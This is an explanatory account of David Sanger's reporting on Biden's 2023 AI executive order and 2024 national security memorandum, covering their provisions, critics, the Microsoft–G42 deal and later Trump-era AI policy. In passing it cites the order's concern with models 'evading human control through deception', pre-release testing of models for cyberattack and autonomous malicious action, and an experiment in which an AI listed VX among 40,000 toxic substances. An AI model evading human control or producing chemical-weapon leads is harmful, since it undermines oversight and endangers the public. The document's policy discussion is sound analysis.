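# David E. Sanger's coverage of Biden's AI executive order and national security memorandum

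## Who Sanger is and how he approaches technology and national security

David E. Sanger is the White House and national security correspondent of The New York Times. He covered the Biden administration's two main directives on artificial intelligence (AI): an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, on AI in defense and intelligence. For most of the past thirty years Sanger has written about how American presidents deal with rival powers, and technology is not his main beat. Between the two directives he published a book, *New Cold Wars*, on the return of superpower conflict with China and Russia. The book's argument is the background to much of what he has said about AI policy.

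### The two directives and the articles about them

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by citing the president's authority under the Constitution and existing law, then states "it is hereby ordered." Such orders affect companies mostly through the rules that agencies go on to write. *Biden Administration Issues Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell a day after the signing, said the order created no immediate obligations for private parties, but that agencies would issue new guidance and regulations over the next three to twelve months. A later president can cancel an order with a signature. Donald Trump revoked this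 one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the risks of autonomous AI systems.

A national security memorandum is also a written instruction from the president, but it goes to officials who handle defense, intelligence and foreign affairs, and part of it can be secret. Biden addressed the 2024 memorandum to the vice president and the heads of agencies. The text the White House published refers to a classified annex on sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

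Section 4.8 of the 2023 order required officials to write the 2024 memorandum (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024, *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*). The law professor Aram Gavoor said on a Lawfare podcast that the officials had 270 days to give the White House a draft. Biden released the finished document about three months after that deadline.

The Times ran an article on each directive the day it came out. Cecilia Kang and Sanger shared the byline on "Biden Issues Executive Order to Create A.I. Safeguards," published October 30, 2023. Sanger alone had the byline on the memorandum article, published October 24, 2024. Kip Currier (2024), who teaches at the University of Pittsburgh, listed it on a blog the next day under Sanger's name and the headline "Biden Administration Outlines Government 'Guardrails' for A.I. Tools."

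The text of the two articles was not accessible on the Times's site, so this account uses only their headlines, bylines and dates. Everything else about Sanger's views comes from his recorded interviews and panels, other outlets' descriptions of his reporting, and government documents.

In *David Sanger*, a biographical note published by The Conference Board, Sanger writes that in talks and broadcasts he tries "to focus on reporting and analysis, not opinion." But he sometimes gives opinions in interviews. In April 2024, in PBS's *David Sanger on "New Cold Wars" and the Return of Superpower Conflict*, he told Walter Isaacson that keeping the most sophisticated chips from China made sense, and that Biden's proposed tariffs on Chinese steel looked like "classic protectionism" and an election-year gambit. He was promoting a book at the time, and although these remarks show what he thinks, they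 are poor evidence of what he and Kang put in a news story.

### Career and earlier books

Sanger joined the Times in 1982, two months after graduating from Harvard, and started as a business correspondent in the early days of Silicon Valley. He has since been on three teams that won Pulitzer Prizes. One traced the causes of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, another wrote about the Clinton administration's struggles to control exports to China, and the most recent uncovered Russia's part in the 2016 American election. In between, he spent six years in Tokyo, where, according to Georgetown University's *David E. Sanger*, he covered Japan's rise as an economic competitor and wrote many of the first articles about North Korea's nuclear weapons program. He moved to Washington in 1994 and has reported on every president since.

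He still covers the same beat. In November 2026, Trump called him a "lowlife" on social media a day after Sanger wrote about a fading rally in chipmaker Nvidia's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Trump calls David Sanger a 'lowlife' after Nvidia stock report* (2026).

Before AI, the technology Sanger knew best was the cyberweapon. In his Times reporting and in *Confront and Conceal* (2012), he revealed an American and Israeli operation, code-named Olympic Games, that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program with malicious software called Stuxnet. *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) argued from such cases that governments can use cyberattacks to damage rivals without setting off a full-scale war, because the attacks are hard to see and trace. In a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*, he compared their effect on American foreign policy to that of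 nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

Sanger's 2018 book argued that cyberattacks let a state hurt a rival without provoking a war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested that argument, because it put two countries with strong cyber forces in an open war. Some of what followed fit. Russia knocked out a European satellite network that Ukraine relied on by attacking its ground modems, and later timed cyberattacks to go with physical ones. But Sanger had also expected Russia to go after the United States much harder than it did, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that this prediction had been completely wrong. His explanation is that Moscow did not want to give NATO, the Western military alliance, a reason to enter the war. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the book's argument, because it suggests Russian leaders did not trust cyberattacks to hurt the United States without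 drawing NATO in.

### The thirty-year mistake

*New Cold Wars*, which Sanger wrote with Mary K. Brooks and published in April 2024, starts from an error that he traces through the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations. American officials believed that trade would tie China and Russia, both former adversaries, to the West, and that China would not risk its export market, or Russia its oil and gas revenue, for territory or tighter control at home. Sanger makes his fullest case on Audible's podcast *In the Room with Peter Bergen*, where he calls this belief a "delusion" and says that officials ignored the contrary evidence whenever it turned up. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first Trump administration had a good approach in its 2017 strategy, which put great-power competition back at the center, but did not follow through.

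Sanger's evidence on Russia is mostly a chronology. Vladimir Putin told a security conference in Munich in 2007 that parts of historic Russia would have to come back. In 2014 he annexed Crimea. A year later Germany signed up for Nord Stream 2, a pipeline to bring in Russian gas while bypassing Ukraine. Sanger argues that Putin could reasonably conclude that the West would complain about an invasion and do little else.

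The Chinese case is more about technology. As president, Bill Clinton argued at Beijing University that the internet would open China up, and said that trying to contain debate online would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall. The Communist Party did contain it. The party used the internet, facial recognition and mobile phone tracking to watch its own citizens, then sold the equipment to other authoritarian governments. Sanger told Audible that Clinton's argument made sense to him when he heard it, and that it had not occurred to him that the party would turn the technology into a tool of repression.

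Sanger says the mistake lasted so long because a government busy with the war on terror fell into wishful thinking, American companies wanted good relations with Beijing and resisted tougher policies, and there was a run of real cooperation. Russia and China both helped in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and Barack Obama reached a climate agreement with Xi Jinping and an arms control treaty with Russia. Sanger thinks these episodes gave people false hope. A defender of the old policy could just as well say it produced them, and the interviews do not settle which description is better.

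Sanger is also more careful about Russia and China than the phrase "thirty years" suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the return of rivalry was more likely than not, but not inevitable. Russia was easier to read because Putin had announced his intentions. Xi, on Sanger's account, hid his aims during his rise, and in almost all their reports at the time, American intelligence agencies predicted that he would bide his time and focus on the domestic economy. The charge of ignoring the evidence is therefore much stronger for Russia than for China, which matters most for AI.

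### What is new about the new rivalry

Sanger studied under the historian Ernest May, who taught students to test an analogy by listing similarities on one side of a sheet of paper and differences on the other. Sanger says the differences between the Cold War and today's rivalries outweigh the similarities. The Cold War had one main adversary and was chiefly a military and nuclear contest, whereas the United States now faces two nuclear-armed rivals that increasingly work together. In an April 2024 NPR interview, published by Central Florida Public Media as *Technology and disinformation places U.S. in multiple cold wars, author argues*, he described the contest with Russia as both a military confrontation and a disinformation war, and the one with China as military, economic and technological, "but mostly technological."

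The American and Chinese economies also depend on each other. Americans did not need anything they bought from the Soviet Union, which Sanger often jokes was just caviar and vodka. They rely on China for a great deal, and China relies on technologies that the United States and its allies still control. This dependence becomes dangerous with advanced chips. By Sanger's figures, Taiwan Semiconductor, which is within a hundred miles of the Chinese coast, makes 90 to 95 percent of the most advanced ones. He also cites a Biden administration projection that, if all its programs went flawlessly, American plants would produce 20 percent of the most needed semiconductors by 2030.

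Sanger nevertheless calls the American response containment, the Cold War term for stopping the spread of Soviet power, and he counts the limits on chip sales to China among Biden's best decisions. Biden repeatedly said he did not want a cold war with China, and Sanger concedes that some of his friends and colleagues dislike the book's title. Their objection has some merit, because containing a major supplier differs from containing a country one barely trades with, as Sanger's own list of differences shows. The label fits the contest over chips and AI much better than it fits the relationship as a whole.

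Sanger told NPR that governments have become more dependent on "the whims of private companies." Microsoft noticed the first Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian government offices and warned the White House. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, kept Ukraine's communications running, but Musk then refused to extend its coverage for an attack on Russian ships off Crimea. If Sanger is right, a president who wants to compete with China in AI has to act partly through firms the government does not own. Sanger's favorite example in the spring of 2024 was a deal in which he believed the White House had done this.

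### The worked example: Microsoft and G42

On April 16, 2024, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 announced that Microsoft would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) noted that the United Arab Emirates' powerful national security adviser oversees G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board.

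Two days later, Sanger said on PBS that the deal, which looked like an American investment in Middle Eastern AI, was really an attempt to keep China out of the region. During the Cold War, American strategists worried about a domino effect, in which communism would spread from one country to the next. In Sanger's view, the question now is who will control the key technologies of the coming decades. He added that the administration had "basically conceived of" the deal, although the United States was not formally a party to it.

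The claim about purpose holds up well. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reports that the deal's terms required G42 to remove all equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from its systems. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the Times that on emerging technology a country "cannot be both in China's camp and our camp." The Times had broken the story, as The Washington Times (2024) acknowledged, so Raimondo's remark comes from the same newspaper's reporting and is not a fully independent check. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024), published in June, is a better check. It reports that the administration said it welcomed the deal for removing Huawei.

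His account of where the deal came from is harder to confirm. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement with G42 on security and responsible AI, "developed in close consultation with" the American and Emirati governments. Being consulted is a much smaller role than coming up with the deal. A company has reasons to play down a government's role in its investments, and Sanger may well have had sources inside the administration, but he named none on the program.

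The order of events also makes Microsoft's investment in G42 look more like a reward for breaking with China than an inducement to do so. G42 announced in December 2023 that it would cut its ties with China, according to GZERO Media, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. In February, under American pressure, it sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft invested in April. The deal was also partly ordinary business, since Axios pointed out that Microsoft would recover much of its outlay as G42 paid for Microsoft's cloud services.

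Sanger told Isaacson that the world is a series of vacuums that one great power or another will fill, and that Washington would need to arrange many more deals like this one, whatever Americans think of industrial policy. More Emirati deals followed. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a fund that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX launched with Microsoft, BlackRock and another American firm in September 2024, with up to $100 billion to invest in data centers and related infrastructure. In January 2025 MGX also joined OpenAI's Stargate Project, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Both deals put Emirati money into ventures with American companies, which is the alignment Sanger wanted, though investors with that much capital may not have needed prompting from the White House.

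## The October 2023 executive order

Three months before Biden signed the 2023 order, Sanger publicly asked whom the government should regulate. On July 21, 2023, he moderated a panel on arms control at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual national security conference. The same day, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes these as promises to put safety mechanisms in place while building new models.

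*New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), the Aspen Security Forum's transcript of the panel, shows why Sanger thought the promises fell short. Anja Manuel, the forum's executive director, had just described an experiment in which researchers asked an AI for toxic substances and got 40,000 within a couple of hours, including the nerve agent VX. She also warned that AI could write malicious code, and that drones in Ukraine were close to choosing and attacking targets on their own. Sanger said this sounded like something "well beyond" the companies' guidelines, because anybody with moderate skill could do what the lab had done. He asked whether the government had to regulate the people building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or whether it should restrict access for different customers.

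Nobody on stage gave him a direct answer. Manuel agreed that the commitments were a bit different from what the panel was discussing and passed the question to Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, who praised the commitments and talked about the Pentagon's own AI principles. Near the end, Manuel added that controls might work for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers use to build other products, but not for every algorithm and not for open-source software.

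### Developers and customers

Biden mostly chose to regulate developers. Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government if they were building or planned to build a "dual-use foundation model." The Federal Register text defines this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

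These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the finished model from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

Because it is hard to know what a model can do before it is trained, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce wrote its own criteria. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

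The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have mostly used in wartime. The government had also used it early in the COVID pandemic to get more N95 respirators made, according to Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*. In the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he was using the law to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used."

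Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report to the government, but gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release. News reports disagreed on this. Zahn (2023), in *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, wrote that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying test, while Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, wrote that it could not block the sale of a deeply flawed one. The text supports Klare. The order is also weaker on testing than Biden suggested, because until the government published its guidance on red-teaming, companies only had to share the results of tests they had chosen to run.

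Klare thought the duty might still work indirectly, since the Defense Department and other big customers might not buy a system that had failed its tests. That depends on those customers learning the results, which section 4.2 requires companies to report only to the government.

The order did much less about customers. Its provisions covered foreign customers who rent computing power from American cloud companies, and aimed mainly to identify them. Commerce had 90 days to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information or lose the right to resell. A further proposal, due within 180 days, would require resellers to check their customers' identities. Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act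 and a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

None of this dealt with the problem Sanger had raised. If anybody with moderate skill could repeat the toxic-substances experiment, they would hardly need 10^26 operations, so the reporting requirement would not cover them. Manuel had called models hard to control when anyone can download their weights (their trained parameters), but the order only told the Commerce Department to consult the public about such models and report to the president within 270 days.

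### The security case and the rest of the order

The order's strongest measure against biological weapons applied to laboratory suppliers. Someone who gets the design of a dangerous virus from an AI system still needs the genetic material, which some companies make to order. The order required the White House science office to write standards for screening customers and the genetic sequences they order. Suppliers could ignore the standards, but agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed them. This screening comes closer to Sanger's idea of restricting customers than anything in the cloud rules, although it would not have stopped anyone from making VX, because VX is a chemical.

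Biden also said at the signing that he would direct the Energy Department to make sure AI systems posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The written instruction was more modest, giving the department 270 days to plan and start building tools to test whether a model can produce dangerous information of this kind, along with safeguards to reduce the risk.

Part of the order's response to cyberattacks was to use AI for defense. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had 180 days to run a trial in which AI helped find and fix flaws in government software. Sanger had said at Aspen that AI might help defenders spot intruders before it helped anyone design better cyberweapons.

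The order left military and intelligence uses of AI for the 2024 memorandum. Under Section 4.8, the memorandum was to guide the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, set risk-management practices for systems that might affect people's rights or safety, and address adversaries' use of the technology. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Scientific American that the gap worried her, both for military uses and surveillance.

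The section on safety and security takes up only about a quarter of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, and part of it is about labeling AI-generated images and audio. The civil rights section, about three pages long, told the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing, and the housing department to explain how tenant-screening software can break the law. The section on workers, about one page long, called for studies of job losses and told the Labor Department to remind employers that people monitored by AI must still be paid for all their hours. Other sections covered visas for AI experts, patents, consumer protection and health care.

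Politics explains some of this range. Boak and O'Brien report that labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House hard to deal with harms that AI was already causing. Biden himself was worried because he thought the government had acted too late on social media, and because he had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of audio. An official quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk compared AI policy to a decathlon, in which the government could not pick safety and skip fairness or privacy. Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* identifies the official as Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI.

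Independent sources show little about how Kang and Sanger presented the order in the Times. Their headline called the measures "safeguards," and a later summary of the order cites their article for the point that the United States was trying to get AI's benefits while limiting its risks. Biden described his aim similarly at the signing. Neither the headline nor the summary shows whether the two reporters thought the order would work.

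### Too much or too little

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the order would wrap AI in "red tape," slow American innovation and help China. It argued that existing laws already covered many of the concerns, according to The Washington Times (2023). All three companies had joined the voluntary July commitments three months before their trade group objected to the government requirements.

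The administration said few developers would have to report anything. An official briefing reporters said the testing rules would not cover systems trained by graduate students or even professors and, as far as he knew, would not cover any system then on the market. He also said the president had no authority to make companies watermark AI-generated content, so the Commerce Department would only help develop the technology and standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the emphasis on testing because "you can’t manage what you can’t measure."

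Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a more specific worry, that the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI." The order's text supports his claim for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Section 4.3 required the Homeland Security Department to work the government's voluntary AI risk framework into its safety guidelines for operators within 180 days. Within 240 days of that, officials were to start making the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. If the department met its first deadline, the second fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office, which left almost no time to carry out the plan.

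Other critics thought the order too weak. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that it lacked "an enforcement and implementation mechanism" and that it called for a lot of action that was unlikely to get a response. Her criticism fits the many parts that only asked for guidance better than it fits the reporting duty, which rested on an existing law. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted more enforcement against biased algorithms. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out that the order did nothing specific to protect the privacy of face scans and voice clones, but she called it "really, really big" and thought the information it gathered would lead to regulation.

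Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, had reason to doubt that agencies would finish the work. He had followed earlier executive orders on AI and could verify that agencies had carried out less than half of the required actions. He also cited a report that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work for the government. Gary Marchant of Arizona State University was more hopeful, because the government buys so much technology that companies might adopt its standards for all their customers.

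Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called the order the strongest set of actions any government had taken on AI safety, but Biden said at the signing that Congress still needed to act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, said the same. Congress had passed no law to replace the order by the time Biden left office, so his successor could revoke it on his own.

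### Revocation and the return of oversight

Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed another order telling officials to revise or cancel earlier policies that hindered American dominance in AI.

The administration became interested in oversight again in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos that could find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump canceled the signing of an AI order on May 21, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and signed a version without a ceremony on June 2.

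Trump's new order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), directed agencies to design a system in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Companies can refuse to give this access. Biden's order had required them to submit information, but not to let officials use their models. Trump's order also rules out reading these provisions to let the government require a license to release a model.

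Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled." He has a point about cybersecurity, which both presidents treated as a reason to look at powerful models before their release. But the 2026 order has nothing like Biden's sections on civil rights and workers, or his screening of DNA orders. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but feared that giving the NSA director so much discretion would let the government punish companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

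On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all made the July 2023 commitments, and Nvidia had joined them in September 2023. The sixth company was SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. All six promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding," and that its text acknowledges Congress might later write these steps into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

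The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Biden's order required the companies to send their test results to the government, whereas the accord's auditors will report to the boards of the companies they audit.

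## The October 2024 national security memorandum

The 2023 order dealt mainly with companies that build AI, while the 2024 memorandum covers how the military, the intelligence agencies and other security officials should use it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to promote international rules for the technology. On a White House press call the day before the release, an official gave a slightly different list, with governing the agencies' own use of AI through "clear rules of the road" as the third item. The memorandum places those rules, which the Times's headline called "guardrails," under the second objective.

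### Keeping the lead and buying faster

Most of the memorandum concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the memorandum mostly leaves out older kinds of AI, such as face recognition, that already had military and intelligence uses.

American companies had built the best frontier models, and Biden wanted to keep them ahead. He made attracting foreign AI experts a national security priority and told the White House chief of staff to help speed up permits for data centers and their power supply. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech at the National Defense University the day the memorandum was released that the country needed to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. CSIS put total American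 generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts. Biden could not order that expansion because Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over money and regulation.

He had more control over counterintelligence. A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. The memorandum gave White House and intelligence staff 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities to help agencies better spot foreign threats to AI and chip companies. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets about training powerful models. Sullivan said the new priority meant "more resources and more personnel," and that officials would give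 AI developers timely information about cyberattacks and spies.

Sullivan wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems "just after they're developed." The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on procurement, which had to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules within 210 days of the memorandum. The group was to look for ways to speed up purchases and help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The council that writes the rules only had to "consider proposing" amendments. Seven months was a slow schedule for an administration that said it had no time to lose.

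### The AI Safety Institute and classified testing

The Biden administration had already created the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An official on the press call described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter." The memorandum made the institute the main point of contact for companies willing to have their models tested before and after release.

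The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Its staff would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. If they found a serious danger, they would tell the developer and recommend fixes, but they could not stop a release. The institute also had to write testing guidance for developers and report its findings to the president at least once a year.

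Other agencies were to run the tests that involve government secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. For chemical and biological risks, officials had 210 days just to write a testing plan, which had to include ways to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

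Officials said the classified annex was mainly about threats from adversaries, so the public cannot see much of what Biden ordered agencies to do about other countries' AI.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The limits on the government's own use of AI are in the framework, a separate document published the same day that officials could update more easily than the memorandum. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an archived copy of the text, divides the riskiest uses into two main groups, those that were prohibited and "high-impact" uses that were allowed if agencies took precautions.

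| Subject | Prohibited | High-impact, allowed with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them | Designing or testing sensitive nuclear materials and devices |
| Immigration and asylum | Making the final decision on a person's status | Significantly influencing that decision |
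| Surveillance | Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action |
| Terrorism suspects | No specific ban | Classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist |
| Intelligence reports | Circulating a report based only on AI without warning readers | Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis |

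A human in the loop is a person who must make or approve a decision. The list of prohibited uses also included inferring someone's emotions from personal data without a lawful reason, and estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff responsible for the estimates.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its benefits and risks, check the quality of its data, test it in realistic conditions and train the operators. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. These requirements took effect after 180 days. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of them for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the rule would seriously obstruct critical operations. Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that prohibited uses could not receive waivers.

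### The argument that limits speed adoption

Sullivan presented the restrictions as a way to speed up the government's adoption of AI. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, arguing that officials are slower to try a system when they doubt that it is safe and reliable. He compared the framework to early railroad safety standards, which let trains run faster. An official on the press call made a similar argument about legal uncertainty, saying that agencies experimented less when they did not know what the rules allowed than they would with a "clear path for use."

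CSIS adds a reason that Sullivan did not mention. Government employees worry that adopting a new tool could break a regulation they have never heard of and damage their careers. A published list of banned uses, with a procedure for approving risky ones, gives them some protection.

The argument is convincing for uses that are clearly allowed or clearly banned. An analyst who wants AI to sort shipping records can see that the framework does not ban it. The argument is weaker for high-impact uses, where agencies got more certainty but also had to complete several new steps before they could start. The officials gave no example of a project that unclear rules had delayed, and no estimate of how long the new steps would take. The waivers suggest that the officials expected some of the precautions to hinder agencies' work.

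### How the Times presented the memorandum

Engadget's *President Biden sets up new AI guardrails for military, intelligence agencies*, published the day the memorandum was released, quotes the Times twice. Engadget does not name the reporter, but the quotations presumably come from Sanger's article of that day. Engadget wrote the rest of the summary in its own words, so its mistakes may not come from Sanger's article.

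In the first quotation, the memorandum aims to limit "the most dystopian possibilities, including the development of autonomous weapons." The published documents do less than this suggests. The framework leaves AI in autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, an existing Pentagon policy, and adds no new limit on developing them. Katrina Manson, a reporter on the press call, asked whether the United States would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and noted that the military was already using AI to help choose targets in the Middle East. The officials cited the framework, the directive and a political declaration that about 60 countries had signed, but did not say whether they would consider a ban.

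The second quotation describes private companies' advances in AI as "national assets" to be protected from spying or theft by foreign adversaries. The phrase does not appear in the memorandum, but it fairly describes the counterintelligence section. Engadget adds that intelligence agencies must help companies secure their work and give them updated intelligence reports. Sullivan promised something similar in his speech. The published text is vaguer. It offers companies "appropriate Government assistance" when necessary and tells several agencies to publish unclassified guidance on threats to AI systems.

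Engadget also says that AI can never decide to launch nuclear weapons or assign asylum status. The nuclear rule is broader and also covers the information a president relies on and the decision to stop using the weapons. The asylum rule is narrower, since AI can strongly influence the decision as long as an official makes the final one. Engadget is wrong to say that AI may not determine whether a suspect is a known terrorist without human intervention, because the framework treats that use as high-impact and does not ban it.

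Biden had 88 days left in office when he released the memorandum. Of the thirty deadlines counted from its date, only two fell within that time, one for the procurement working group and the other for a coordinating group of chief AI officers. The 90-day tasks came due two days after Trump took office. The deadlines still applied under Trump unless he changed or canceled them, although Engadget reports that most will "lapse" after Biden's term.

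The press call and Sullivan's speech put more emphasis on speed. An official warned that if the government failed to adopt AI, it could face "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China." Sullivan said the United States could have the best models and still lose because it "didn't put it on the field." Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, also read the memorandum as more a call to action than for restraint. The word "Guardrails" in the Times's headline and the line about dystopian possibilities emphasize the restraints. The line about national assets shows that the Times also covered the competitive side, but a headline and two quotations are not enough to tell how much of the article Sanger gave to each.

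### Scope, feasibility and secrecy

Policy analysts mostly welcomed the memorandum's aims but doubted that agencies could carry them out. CSIS noted that agencies had struggled for years to reform hiring and purchasing. Daniel Castro, in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, asked why agencies that could fix these problems for AI had not fixed them for cybersecurity or cloud computing. He praised the focus on competition and thought the measures to support and protect American AI were the strongest part. But he thought Biden had ignored the risk that his own regulators' antitrust cases could weaken the companies Biden was trying to protect.

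Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, questioned the memorandum's focus on frontier models. Sam Bresnick wrote that such models might help with logistics and military decisions but were largely unproven in these uses. The memorandum did not cover the smaller models that run on drones and other equipment, although these models already had many uses. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security made a similar point. He also warned that China could gain more say over AI standards by building systems and skills in developing countries while Washington talked about norms.

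Colin Shea-Blymyer, also at CSET, counted eight tasks due within the next year that fell wholly or partly to the AI Safety Institute, which was short of money and staff. He also thought its role was unclear relative to agencies such as the NSA.

In July 2024, before the memorandum came out, more than a dozen civil liberties groups wrote to Sullivan and other officials asking for strong safeguards. They also complained that the public knew little about the AI that security agencies already used, according to AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024). After the release, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, collected reactions from nine experts. Two of them, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, objected to the word "solely" in the framework's rule that agencies may not track people based "solely" on their exercise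 of constitutional rights. Both said that an agency could usually find some additional reason.

Their larger complaint was that agencies would police themselves in secret. Each agency would publish the number of waivers it granted, but Patel said that past reports from internal privacy officers had often been sanitized. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, found no requirement to report to Congress and thought a group led by the National Security Council should review high-impact uses. Toomey also said that people harmed by these systems would get no notice and have no way to appeal. That is true for the general public, including travelers and asylum seekers, but the framework tells agencies to notify their own employees when AI contributes to an adverse decision about their jobs, and to offer an appeal where practicable.

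Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute had the opposite worry. He said China would not observe American limits, so officials should keep checking that the lists did not rule out useful work.

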